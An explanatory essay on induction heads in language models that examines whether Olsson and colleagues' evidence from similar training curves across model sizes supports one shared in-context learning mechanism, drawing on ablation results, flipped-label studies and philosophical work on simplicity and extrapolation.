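# Whether the smooth scaling of induction-head behaviour from small to large language models supports a single shared mechanism

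## What are induction heads, and how is in-context learning measured?

An induction head is a component of a language model that helps the model continue repeated text. When a token (a word or piece of a word) appears again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these components in models with only two layers and named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Both papers came from the AI company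 Anthropic.

### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens and, at every position, give each token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes little more than the token there. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Olsson and colleagues studied models with one to 40 layers.

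Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At a given position, a head divides a total attention of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each in proportion to its share. In ordinary models, the attention heads are followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLP layers, partly because MLP layers are hard to interpret.

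The loss at a token measures how badly the model predicted that token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token, in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", where the natural next word is "Susie". A model could predict "Susie" from an association between the two words stored during training, or it could use an induction head to retrieve the word from earlier in the text.

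Two heads in different layers work together. The one in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and writes that position's token into the current position's vector. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. After the head runs, the vector at "Susie" encodes both the current token, "Susie", and the previous token, "Granny". Likewise, the vector at "comes" now encodes that the previous token was "Susie".

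The induction head sits in a later layer and acts at the final "Granny". Like every attention head, it has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head attends. The current position supplies a query vector, each available position supplies a key vector, and attention goes to the positions whose keys best match the query. In an induction head, the query carries the current token, "Granny", while each key carries the token just before its position, which the previous-token head recorded there. "Susie" follows the earlier "Granny", so it receives most of the attention. Elhage and colleagues describe this shift of the keys by one token as the central trick of the circuit, since a match on "Granny" directs attention to the word that came after it.

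The output-value part determines what the head passes on from the position it attends to. Here it passes on the token's identity, which raises the logit of "Susie" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). If the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special marker at the start of the text and do nothing.

Whenever A was followed by B, a new A makes B more likely, whatever the tokens are and even if the pair never occurred in training. Applied token after token, this rule reproduces whole phrases. It can also produce wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* through training. As induction heads formed, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage, but worse at completing the first "Mrs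 Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes the attention score between two positions from the vectors at those two positions alone. In the first layer, the vector at "Susie" contains no information about its neighbour, so no first-layer head can identify it as the word after "Granny". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information to the vector first, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's output. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, which does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. One-layer models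 with this change showed the marked improvement over the course of a text that ordinary one-layer models lack.

### Recognising an induction head by what it does

In a small attention-only model, researchers can identify the circuit from the weights. This is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues chose a definition that applies to models of any size. On their definition, an induction head is any head that, given a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that would come next if the repetition continued (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that a head has to rely on the repetition, because in ordinary prose it might reach the right word through learned knowledge of which words go together.

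The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, who call it the induction score, draw 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and then repeat them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. For each token in the second copy, they record how much attention the head gives to the token that came right after its twin in the first copy:

prefix-matching score = (1/50) × Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), with i running from 1 to 50

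Here A(x → y) is the attention the head gives to y when the model is processing x. (For the last token, the one "after its twin" is the first token of the second copy.) The attention from the second copy's 50 tokens adds up to 50, so dividing by 50 keeps the score between 0 and 1. Yin and Steinhardt average the result over 1,000 random sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. Olsson and colleagues used a similar method, with four successive copies of 25 random tokens and an average over ten examples.

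The copying score measures the second property. Olsson and colleagues feed the head 25 random tokens and compute how much its output, without processing by later layers, raises or lowers each token's logit relative to the average. They keep only the increases and calculate the share that goes to the attended token. They then rescale this share to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the token it attends to.

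Neither score has a natural cut-off, so researchers have to decide where to draw the line. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the small version of GPT-2, identified two induction heads that ranked among the five with the highest induction scores, then checked separately that they copy.

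The definition is therefore behavioural, covering what a head does on random repeated text but not how the head is built. A head that produced the same attention pattern by some other route, without a previous-token head, would score just as high. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score correlates well with a measure, computed from the weights, of how far a head matches the current token against what previous-token heads have written. In a large model, a high score shows that a head has the behaviour, but showing how the head produces it requires separate evidence.

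### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. The better-known meaning comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3. The input contains worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100 in that paper, followed by a new case for the model to answer. On CoQA, a question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with as many as would fit in the input. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases that a model answers correctly after seeing a few such examples. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, measure it on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

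In the second, broader meaning, in-context learning is the fall in loss along a text. In most texts, later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context. Olsson and colleagues chose this meaning because it does not depend on a selection of tasks, though they acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

Their measure compares two positions, the 50th token and the 500th, and averages the loss at each over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. The choice was somewhat arbitrary, by their own account. By the 50th token a reader knows the language and the type of document, and the 500th is close to the end. They called the result the in-context learning score and subtracted the earlier loss from the later one, so that more improvement gave a more negative number. Yin and Steinhardt recommend the plainer name "token-loss difference" and turn the subtraction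 round:

token-loss difference = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token)

Olsson and colleagues report a difference of roughly 0.4 nats between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens for their trained models with more than one layer. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, this difference means that the probability is typically about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. If the typical probability is 10% at the 50th token, it is about 15% at the 500th. "Typical" here means the geometric mean over all the texts, because the measure averages logarithms of probabilities. On individual texts the ratio can be far larger or smaller, and even below 1.

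The measure concerns improvement within a text, and a model with a larger difference may still predict worse overall. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, came across such a case. They compared a standard model with a "looped" one, which runs the same block of layers several times over. The looped model's loss fell further between the early and late positions, yet it was still higher than the standard model's at the end of the text. (Their version of the measure averages over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510, to smooth out spikes at single tokens.)

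Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference also need not improve together. An induction head helps with the second because names and phrases recur in most texts, and repeating them lowers the loss late in the text. But a few-shot prompt may contain nothing for it to copy. If the examples pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, and the new case is Peru, "Lima" appears nowhere in the input. Kapl and colleagues call the two measurements "related but distinct" and allow that different mechanisms may underlie them. Yin and Steinhardt go further and attribute few-shot accuracy mainly to function vector (FV) heads, whose output encodes which task the examples show.

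### Ablation

A high score shows what a head does on a test sequence, but not whether the model relies on that head. To test that, researchers use ablation, in which they disable the head, run the model again and measure any drop in performance.

The simplest method is zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros. Olsson and colleagues applied it to their small models, one head at a time, in two versions. In a full ablation, the change can affect everything in later layers. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record where every head attends, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed to the recorded ones. The second version does not reveal a previous-token head's contribution to the induction circuit, because that head contributes by influencing where an induction head attends.

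Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. Later layers were trained with that head active, so suddenly setting its output to zero can give them a kind of input that never occurred in training. Some of the resulting damage may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing the head's function. Mean ablation keeps the head's usual output level and removes only what was specific to the text at hand. As a control, they also disable the same number of randomly chosen heads, since any damage to a model is likely to reduce its performance. Their main findings held under other ablation methods.

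Ablation results still need interpretation, because damaging a model can increase its measured in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues disabled heads other than induction heads in small attention-only models, the token-loss difference mostly increased. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context. If an ablation impairs its use of general knowledge, more tokens depend on context, and the gap between early and late losses widens.

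Researchers can test how well they understand a head by replacing its attention with a simple rule and measuring how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head the rule reverses. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this for two-layer attention-only models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the token before" reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a rule of exact matching reversed about 65%, and also allowing matches on the last two tokens reversed another 10%. Even in these models, the smallest that have the circuit, the textbook account leaves part of the induction head's effect unexplained.

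Large models also contain heads with high prefix-matching scores, and the token-loss difference in large models is close to that in small models, which researchers understand far better. Does this similarity show that the same mechanism operates at every size and accounts for most in-context learning in large models too?

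## Which measurements stay the same from small to large models, and which change?

The comparison between small and large models rests mainly on 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues measured repeatedly during training.

### The 34 models

Twelve of the models are small, with one to six layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Six are attention-only and six also have MLP layers. The team trained them for this study on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code, and saved 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each.

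Anthropic's six "full-scale" models all have MLP layers and span a thousandfold range in size. The parameter counts below exclude the weights that convert tokens into vectors.

| Layers | Parameters | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
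| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

The team saved 15 snapshots of each model, or 14 for the largest, at doubling intervals (after 32 training steps, 64, 128 and so on), with one or two more at the end. At about a million tokens per step, these include snapshots near 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. The two largest models processed more tokens per step after 2.1 billion tokens, so their later snapshots are even further apart.

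The remaining models are variants. One group repeats the small models but trains them only on internet books. Another contains one- and two-layer models with the blended keys described earlier, plus ordinary models for comparison. Blended keys let a single layer do what the induction circuit does.

The full-scale models differ from the small ones in more than size. Some of their heads can attend only to a fixed stretch of nearby tokens, and their training data was an improved version of the small models' mix. A contrast between a six-layer small model and the 13-billion-parameter model may therefore have causes other than size, and these differences affect comparisons within the full-scale series less. The team also trained each model only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so the study gives no estimate of how much the measurements would vary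 by chance between training runs.

### What stays the same

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumps early in training from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and it stays near that level until training ends. Olsson and colleagues call the short period of the jump the phase change and place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the small models they also give a range of about 1 to 3 billion, so the boundaries are approximate. The difference never jumps in ordinary one-layer models, but it does in the one-layer model with blended keys.

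A scheduled change in the training settings might have produced a jump at the same time in every model. In the small models, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) finished its planned initial rise at 1.5 billion tokens, within the earlier range but before the later one. However, the two-layer models with blended keys jumped sooner than ordinary two-layer models trained in the same way, so the schedule alone does not determine the timing. The small models trained only on books also went through the phase change in the same way as the others.

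Induction heads appear in the same window, again except in ordinary one-layer models, which never form them. The overall loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but during the phase change it briefly falls faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues found no other point in training where this happens.

The small models provide much better evidence of how closely these events coincide. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, each small model has about 50 snapshots and each full-scale model has at most one. For a full-scale model, "at the same time" can therefore mean only "between the same two or three snapshots". Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that coincidence is less surprising and weaker evidence with only 15 snapshots.

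The level of 0.4 nats does not depend much on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. When the team compared the last token of a full-length text, the 8,192nd, with various earlier ones, the full-scale models still differed only slightly, and for some choices the smaller models scored slightly better. The larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins.

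### The plot of per-token losses

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. To compare models in more detail, Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each taken from a different text. Each snapshot's losses are the coordinates of a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. Two snapshots are close together in this space if they predict the same tokens well and the same tokens badly.

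Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces this space to two dimensions. It finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. The team plotted each snapshot by its position along these two directions. Joining one model's snapshots in order shows the path its predictions took during training.

All models with more than one layer follow similar paths, which turn sharply during the phase change. The path of an ordinary one-layer model has no such turn. The plot compares only the models' predictions and contains no information about what happens inside them. It also covers only two directions, and Olsson and colleagues note that models move in others as well.

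In the *Harry Potter* passage mentioned earlier, most of the changes in prediction were at tokens that occur several times, which may help explain the turn. The team describes this change as similar across all the models, but offers the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

### Abrupt in training, flat across sizes

Olsson and colleagues describe many of their results as "smoothly continuous from small to large models", but the token-loss difference does not increase gradually with model size or over training. Its final value barely changes across models from two layers to 40. During training the change is abrupt, with more than 75% of a model's final difference developing within the phase change.

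The timing of the phase change is also roughly constant when measured in tokens, but it varies widely as a share of training. The period from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes up a quarter of a small model's training, whereas in the large models the phase change comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through. "Continuous" also describes only six model sizes in the full-scale series, each three to five times as large as the one before.

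### What differs between small and large models

The position of the induction heads is the clearest difference. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In small models with MLPs and five or six layers, they form more often in the second-to-last layer. In the full-scale models they form even earlier in the network, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half.

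Part of this shift is unavoidable, because an induction head needs an earlier layer beneath it, so in a two-layer model it can form only in the last layer. That does not explain why induction heads formed in the sixth layer of the six-layer attention-only model, when they could have formed in the second. Size is not the only influence, since adding MLP layers to a small model also moves the heads. In a large model, many more layers come after the induction heads and can process their output further.

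The distribution of prefix-matching and copying scores is sharper in small models than in full-scale ones, which makes it easier to draw a cut-off between induction heads and other heads. At both scales, heads with high prefix-matching scores tend to have positive copying scores. But the full-scale models with more than 16 layers contain a few exceptions. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, as an induction head does, but lower that token's logit instead of raising it. Olsson and colleagues call them "anti-copying" heads and leave their function as an open question.

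Models of different sizes also learn at different speeds, measured by how quickly their loss falls relative to the logarithm of the number of training tokens. The sizes that improved faster before the phase change improved more slowly after it. Olsson and colleagues take this reversal as a further sign that the phase change is an important transition. The reversal also shows that the course of training depends on model size, even though the token-loss difference ends up the same across sizes.

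### Measurements missing for the large models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations, all in small models. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appear to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. To test whether removing a head reverses the phase change, the team subtracted the 10,000 per-token losses at the start of the change from those at the end, which gives the direction in which the model's predictions had moved. Ablating an induction head shifted the losses in the opposite direction.

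Even the small models differed in some ways. The six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that is not an induction head, yet ablating it also had an effect much like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, ablating one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from ablating the others. In the four-layer model with MLP layers, particular heads stood out much less clearly than in any other model. Olsson and colleagues list all three as unexplained.

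The team did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much compute. Each ablation means running the model on 10,000 texts, and in the models they did ablate, they repeated this for every head at every snapshot. The compute for one run is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and they estimate that the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33. The compute needed to ablate every head in one snapshot therefore grows roughly as N^1.33, making it about 10,000 times as high for 13 billion parameters as for 13 million. The head counts in the table above rise 50-fold, which puts the factor closer to 50,000.

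The weight-based measure of whether a head matches tokens through previous-token heads is also published only for the small models. For the full-scale models, the evidence across training consists of losses and of scores for what individual heads do.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied its behavioural definition of induction heads to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families from outside Anthropic. He found potential induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT2-XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. When he gave the models a *Harry Potter* passage with its first paragraph repeated, nearly every token in the repetition attended to the token that had followed its earlier copy. This is good evidence that large models trained by other groups also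 have induction heads. However, Lieberum did not ablate the heads, and the middle layers are somewhat later than the layers that contain most induction heads in Anthropic's largest models.

### Few-shot behaviour and flipped labels

Few-shot accuracy changes with model size differently from the token-loss difference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that accuracy on particular tasks, such as arithmetic, could change abruptly with model size while the average loss improved predictably. Later experiments flipped the labels of the examples in the input to test whether models of different sizes also use those examples differently.

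In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the wrong labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative". They used 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels. On a task with two possible answers, a model that ignores the wrong labels keeps its usual accuracy, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that follows the wrong labels scores well below 50%. When every label was flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The smaller models' accuracy fell much less and often stayed at or above chance.

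They also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could succeed only by learning from the examples which word went with which class. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did clearly better. But on several easier tasks, even small models beat chance.

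Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the usual meaning of a label emerges with scale. Their results support an effect of size, but size is not the only factor. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of every GPT-3 model they tested fell only to chance. The paper counts all of these models as "small" for that reason, including one that apparently has 175 billion parameters, so it sorts models by the behaviour that size is supposed to explain. The PaLM models offer a better comparison because they share their training data and procedure, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. But the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, a version of the same models with further training on written instructions, did not fall below chance at any size.

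Later work has not settled where the boundary lies. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on a set of film reviews with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. The flipped-label score is close to guessing and resembles what Wei and colleagues saw in their smaller models. (Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate is zero by definition because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do.) *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels, even at the largest number of examples tested.

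*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. One of the two, Mamba2, has no transformer-style attention heads. The models that use attention gained the most from additional examples, but the learning curves had the same general shape.

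The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to take on a persona. A model that doesn't follow flipped labels after eight examples might therefore follow them after many more.

A difference in behaviour between sizes does not have to come from a different kind of computation. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, worked this out for a highly simplified transformer, with one layer and one head, that learns to predict a number from a list of input features. They represented model size by a limit r on how many independent directions in the input the model can use. If the directions are ranked by how much the inputs vary along them, the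 best possible model gives direction i the weight

vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + Λ) for i ≤ r, and 0 for i > r

Here N is the number of examples per prompt in training, λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, and Λ is the sum of all the variances. The formula for the directions in use is the same at every size. A larger model uses more directions, including minor ones that carry proportionately more noise, so wrong labels in the examples affect it more. Shi and colleagues found a similar result in a two-layer model where the number of heads represents size, and they report that experiments with Llama models agree with the theory. In the one-layer case, at least, small and large models respond differently to the same examples while applying the same rule. A one-layer model is too shallow to contain an induction circuit, so this result bears on language models only by analogy.

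## How does the argument get from similar curves to one mechanism?

The 2022 paper gives six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Taken together, the first five make a stronger case for small models than for large ones. In the sixth, the continuity argument, Olsson and colleagues carry the result over to large models. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

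1. In small models, induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference.
2. Small and large models give similar measurements. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumps by about the same amount, induction heads form, and the model follows a similar path in the plot of per-token losses.
3. If the mechanism changed somewhere between the small and the large models, at least one of these measurements would show it.
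4. Therefore the mechanism is the same in large models, and induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference there too.

Olsson and colleagues imply the third premise by challenging anyone who doubts the conclusion to say where the change happens and "why is there no visible sign of the change in all our measurements?" Their data give the premise some support because they include one case in which the mechanism depends on size. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, and they also lack the jump, the bump in the loss curve and the turn in the plot. The measurements therefore differ when induction heads are missing. It is less clear that they would differ if a large model kept its induction heads but relied mainly on something else.

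The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because a large model could contain the same induction circuit as a small one and still get most of its in-context learning from other components.

### What the other five arguments contribute

Olsson and colleagues rate each argument by the strength and type of its evidence. They do this separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute the majority. Their ratings for the majority claim are:

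| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when the token-loss difference jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Blended keys shift the timing of the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces the difference | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No rating |
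| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The known workings of the circuit should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Continuity from small to large models | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

If induction heads were only one of several major causes, the experiment with blended keys should have shown part of the improvement early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues judge that the results are consistent with induction heads being the main cause, but they report this experiment only for models with one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and add that in larger models this mechanism may not explain all of it.

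Ablation provides the strongest evidence, and it is clearest in attention-only models. In these models, any path to the output that bypasses the attention heads depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. The heads' contributions are also very nearly additive, so removing one head gives a fair measure of what it contributed. In models with MLP layers, the contributions no longer simply add. Removing a head may disrupt an MLP layer that didn't need the head's information, which makes the head look more important than it is. An MLP layer may also use two heads when either would be enough, so removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. For these reasons, Olsson and colleagues call their ablations of models with MLPs only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

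The argument from the circuit's workings is useful mainly because it rules out other explanations in the smallest models. In two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could identify only one other candidate, simple copying heads, which raise the probability of tokens they attend to without matching what came before. One-layer models also have such heads, but these models show no comparable improvement over the course of a text.

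Each group of models gets the rating of its best argument. The evidence that induction heads contribute the majority of in-context learning is rated "strong, causal" for small attention-only models, "medium, causal" for small models with MLPs and "medium, correlational" for large models. The evidence that they contribute some in-context learning is rated "strong, causal" for both groups of small models and "medium, correlational & mechanistic" for large models.

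The "medium" rating for large models comes from the timing argument. The continuity argument does not raise it, and its own rating, "analogy", is a type of evidence rather than a strength. The two arguments are not independent, because the large models' curves are both the evidence on timing and half of the comparison in the continuity argument. Counting both arguments in full therefore counts those curves twice. The continuity argument adds a link to the causal results from small models. Those results are firmest for attention-only models, but every full-scale model has MLP layers, so the extrapolation is across architecture as well as size.

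### The simplest explanation, or a matter of judgment

Olsson and colleagues describe the step to large models in two ways. In their summary of the six arguments, they write that the smooth continuity of the data suggests "the simplest explanation is that mechanisms are the same". In the section that makes the argument, they do not mention simplicity. They call the step an extended inference from the earlier arguments and say that how far one can reasonably infer from small models to large ones is "obviously" a matter of judgment.

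That section also contains two warnings missing from the summary, so the summary's claim is stronger than the one Olsson and colleagues defend. The first is that large models often behave very differently from small ones, so extrapolating across many orders of magnitude requires caution. The second is that the larger number of heads in a large model could support other mechanisms that form during the phase change and eventually do more than induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative.

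### Three claims in one conclusion

"The mechanisms are the same" combines three claims, and the curves support them to very different degrees.

We hardly need the continuity argument to show that large models have induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of their large models directly. They define induction heads by behaviour, so high scores are enough to establish the claim.

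The implementation claim is that large models build induction heads from the same circuit as small models, with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. None of the published curves for the full-scale models measures this, and the same behaviour need not come from the same circuit. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second design in GPT-2. Similar curves support the implementation claim only indirectly, on the assumption that similar training probably leads to similar solutions. Olsson and colleagues' own hypothesis is looser, since it allows for "the same or similar mechanism" without specifying how similar the circuits must be.

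The majority claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The token-loss difference is a total, so a value of 0.4 nats in two models doesn't show whether their components contribute to it in the same way. Timing offers slight support for the claim, since more than 75% of the final difference develops while induction heads form. But Olsson and colleagues call it naive to credit the heads with that share, because models may at that point learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to appear together. They also consider the majority claim more secure for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training, since much could change during the period in between, about 98% of training in the largest models, while the total stays constant.

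### When simplicity is evidence

One mechanism is a simpler explanation than two. Whether that makes it more likely to be true is a question that the philosopher Elliott Sober has worked on for decades. In *Let's razor Ockham's razor* (1990), he argues that simplicity never counts in its own right. When it does count, it reflects something more fundamental, which depends on what is already known about the subject. He makes the point with Bayes' theorem:

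P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E. P(H) is the prior probability of H, before the evidence. P(E | H), called the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the same for both hypotheses in a comparison, so it cancels. Simplicity can therefore make a difference only if the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable or was more probable to begin with.

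An example that goes back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon shows the first route. Two students hand in identical essays. A match is expected if they copied from the same source, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if they worked separately. This difference in probability makes the single source the better explanation. If the task had been to name the capital of France, identical answers would be likely either way, so the match would be almost no evidence of copying, even though a single source would still be the simpler explanation.

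Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, states the rule that evidence favours one hypothesis over another precisely when the first gives the evidence a higher probability. He has identified assumptions under which this rule favours a common cause over separate causes, and others under which it favours separate causes. According to a review of his book *Ockham's Razors* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he typically specifies what makes one hypothesis simpler, finds conditions under which the simpler one makes the evidence more probable, and then asks whether those conditions are plausible. For the continuity argument, simplicity means fewer mechanisms, and the condition is that a change of mechanism would probably have disturbed the curves. This condition is the argument's third premise, so an appeal to simplicity still depends on that premise.

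If the two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the choice between them depends on their priors. Sober's example in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* is the ring that musk oxen form when wolves attack, with the adult males on the outside. Some biologists explained the ring by group selection, arguing that groups that defend themselves this way outlast groups that do not. George Williams preferred a simpler account in which each animal does what is best for itself. The large males stand their ground and the smaller animals run to the middle, which produces a ring. Since both accounts predict the ring, observing it does not favour either. Preferring the simpler account requires an independent reason to think group selection is less likely.

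#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before seeing any curves, a researcher gives even odds to "one mechanism at all sizes" and "a change of mechanism". Suppose also that with one mechanism the curves would look flat across sizes with probability 0.9. The result then depends on how often they would look flat despite a change:

- If that probability is 0.1, the flat curves raise the probability of one mechanism to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.
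- If it is 0.6, they raise it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

The curves are equally flat in both cases, and a single mechanism is an equally simple explanation of each. The cases differ only in how well the measurements would have detected a change.

Several measurements help only if each could have gone differently from the others. Olsson and colleagues list four similarities: the phase change, the size of the jump, the path in the plot and the formation of induction heads. In the weaker case above, a flat result is 1.5 times as probable with one mechanism as with a change of mechanism. Four such results, if independent, would give a combined ratio of about 5 and a probability of about 84% that there is one mechanism. But if all four reflect a single event in training, they are closer to one result, and the probability stays near 60%. The losses that produce the jump also determine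 the path in the plot, so at least those two results are not independent.

#### What a common cause leaves open

Even strong evidence that the curves have a common cause would not show what that cause is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on Ockham's razor explains that when two of a child's abilities change together, the correlation is evidence of a common cause, but it leaves open what kind of change that cause is. Language models of different sizes may share a circuit, but they also learn from similar text, in which names and phrases recur. Any mechanism that used this repetition would lower the loss late in a text.

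Sober also distinguishes two uses of Ockham's razor. If there is evidence for A and none for B, the "razor of silence" means taking no position on B, while the "razor of denial" means concluding that B is false. He considers the first unproblematic and rejects the second. The razor of silence is enough for the presence claim, because large models can have induction heads whatever else they contain. The majority claim requires the razor of denial, because it holds only if no other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, accounts for most of the behaviour, and a lack of evidence for such mechanisms does not establish that.

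### Extrapolating from model organisms

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a substance on rats to learn about humans. Researchers need a model organism only when they cannot study the target fully, but to know that the model organism is suitable, they seem to need the knowledge of the target that they lack. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

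One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result transfers unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the model and the target. Challenging doubters to say where the mechanism changes comes close to simple induction, because they had to name a difference when nobody had examined the insides of large models closely enough to find one. But Olsson and colleagues had measured the large models in several ways, which simple induction does not require.

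Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers break the causal process into stages and compare the model and the target at those where a difference is most likely to matter. His main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. The first of the two phases of its metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxify it very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole process in people.

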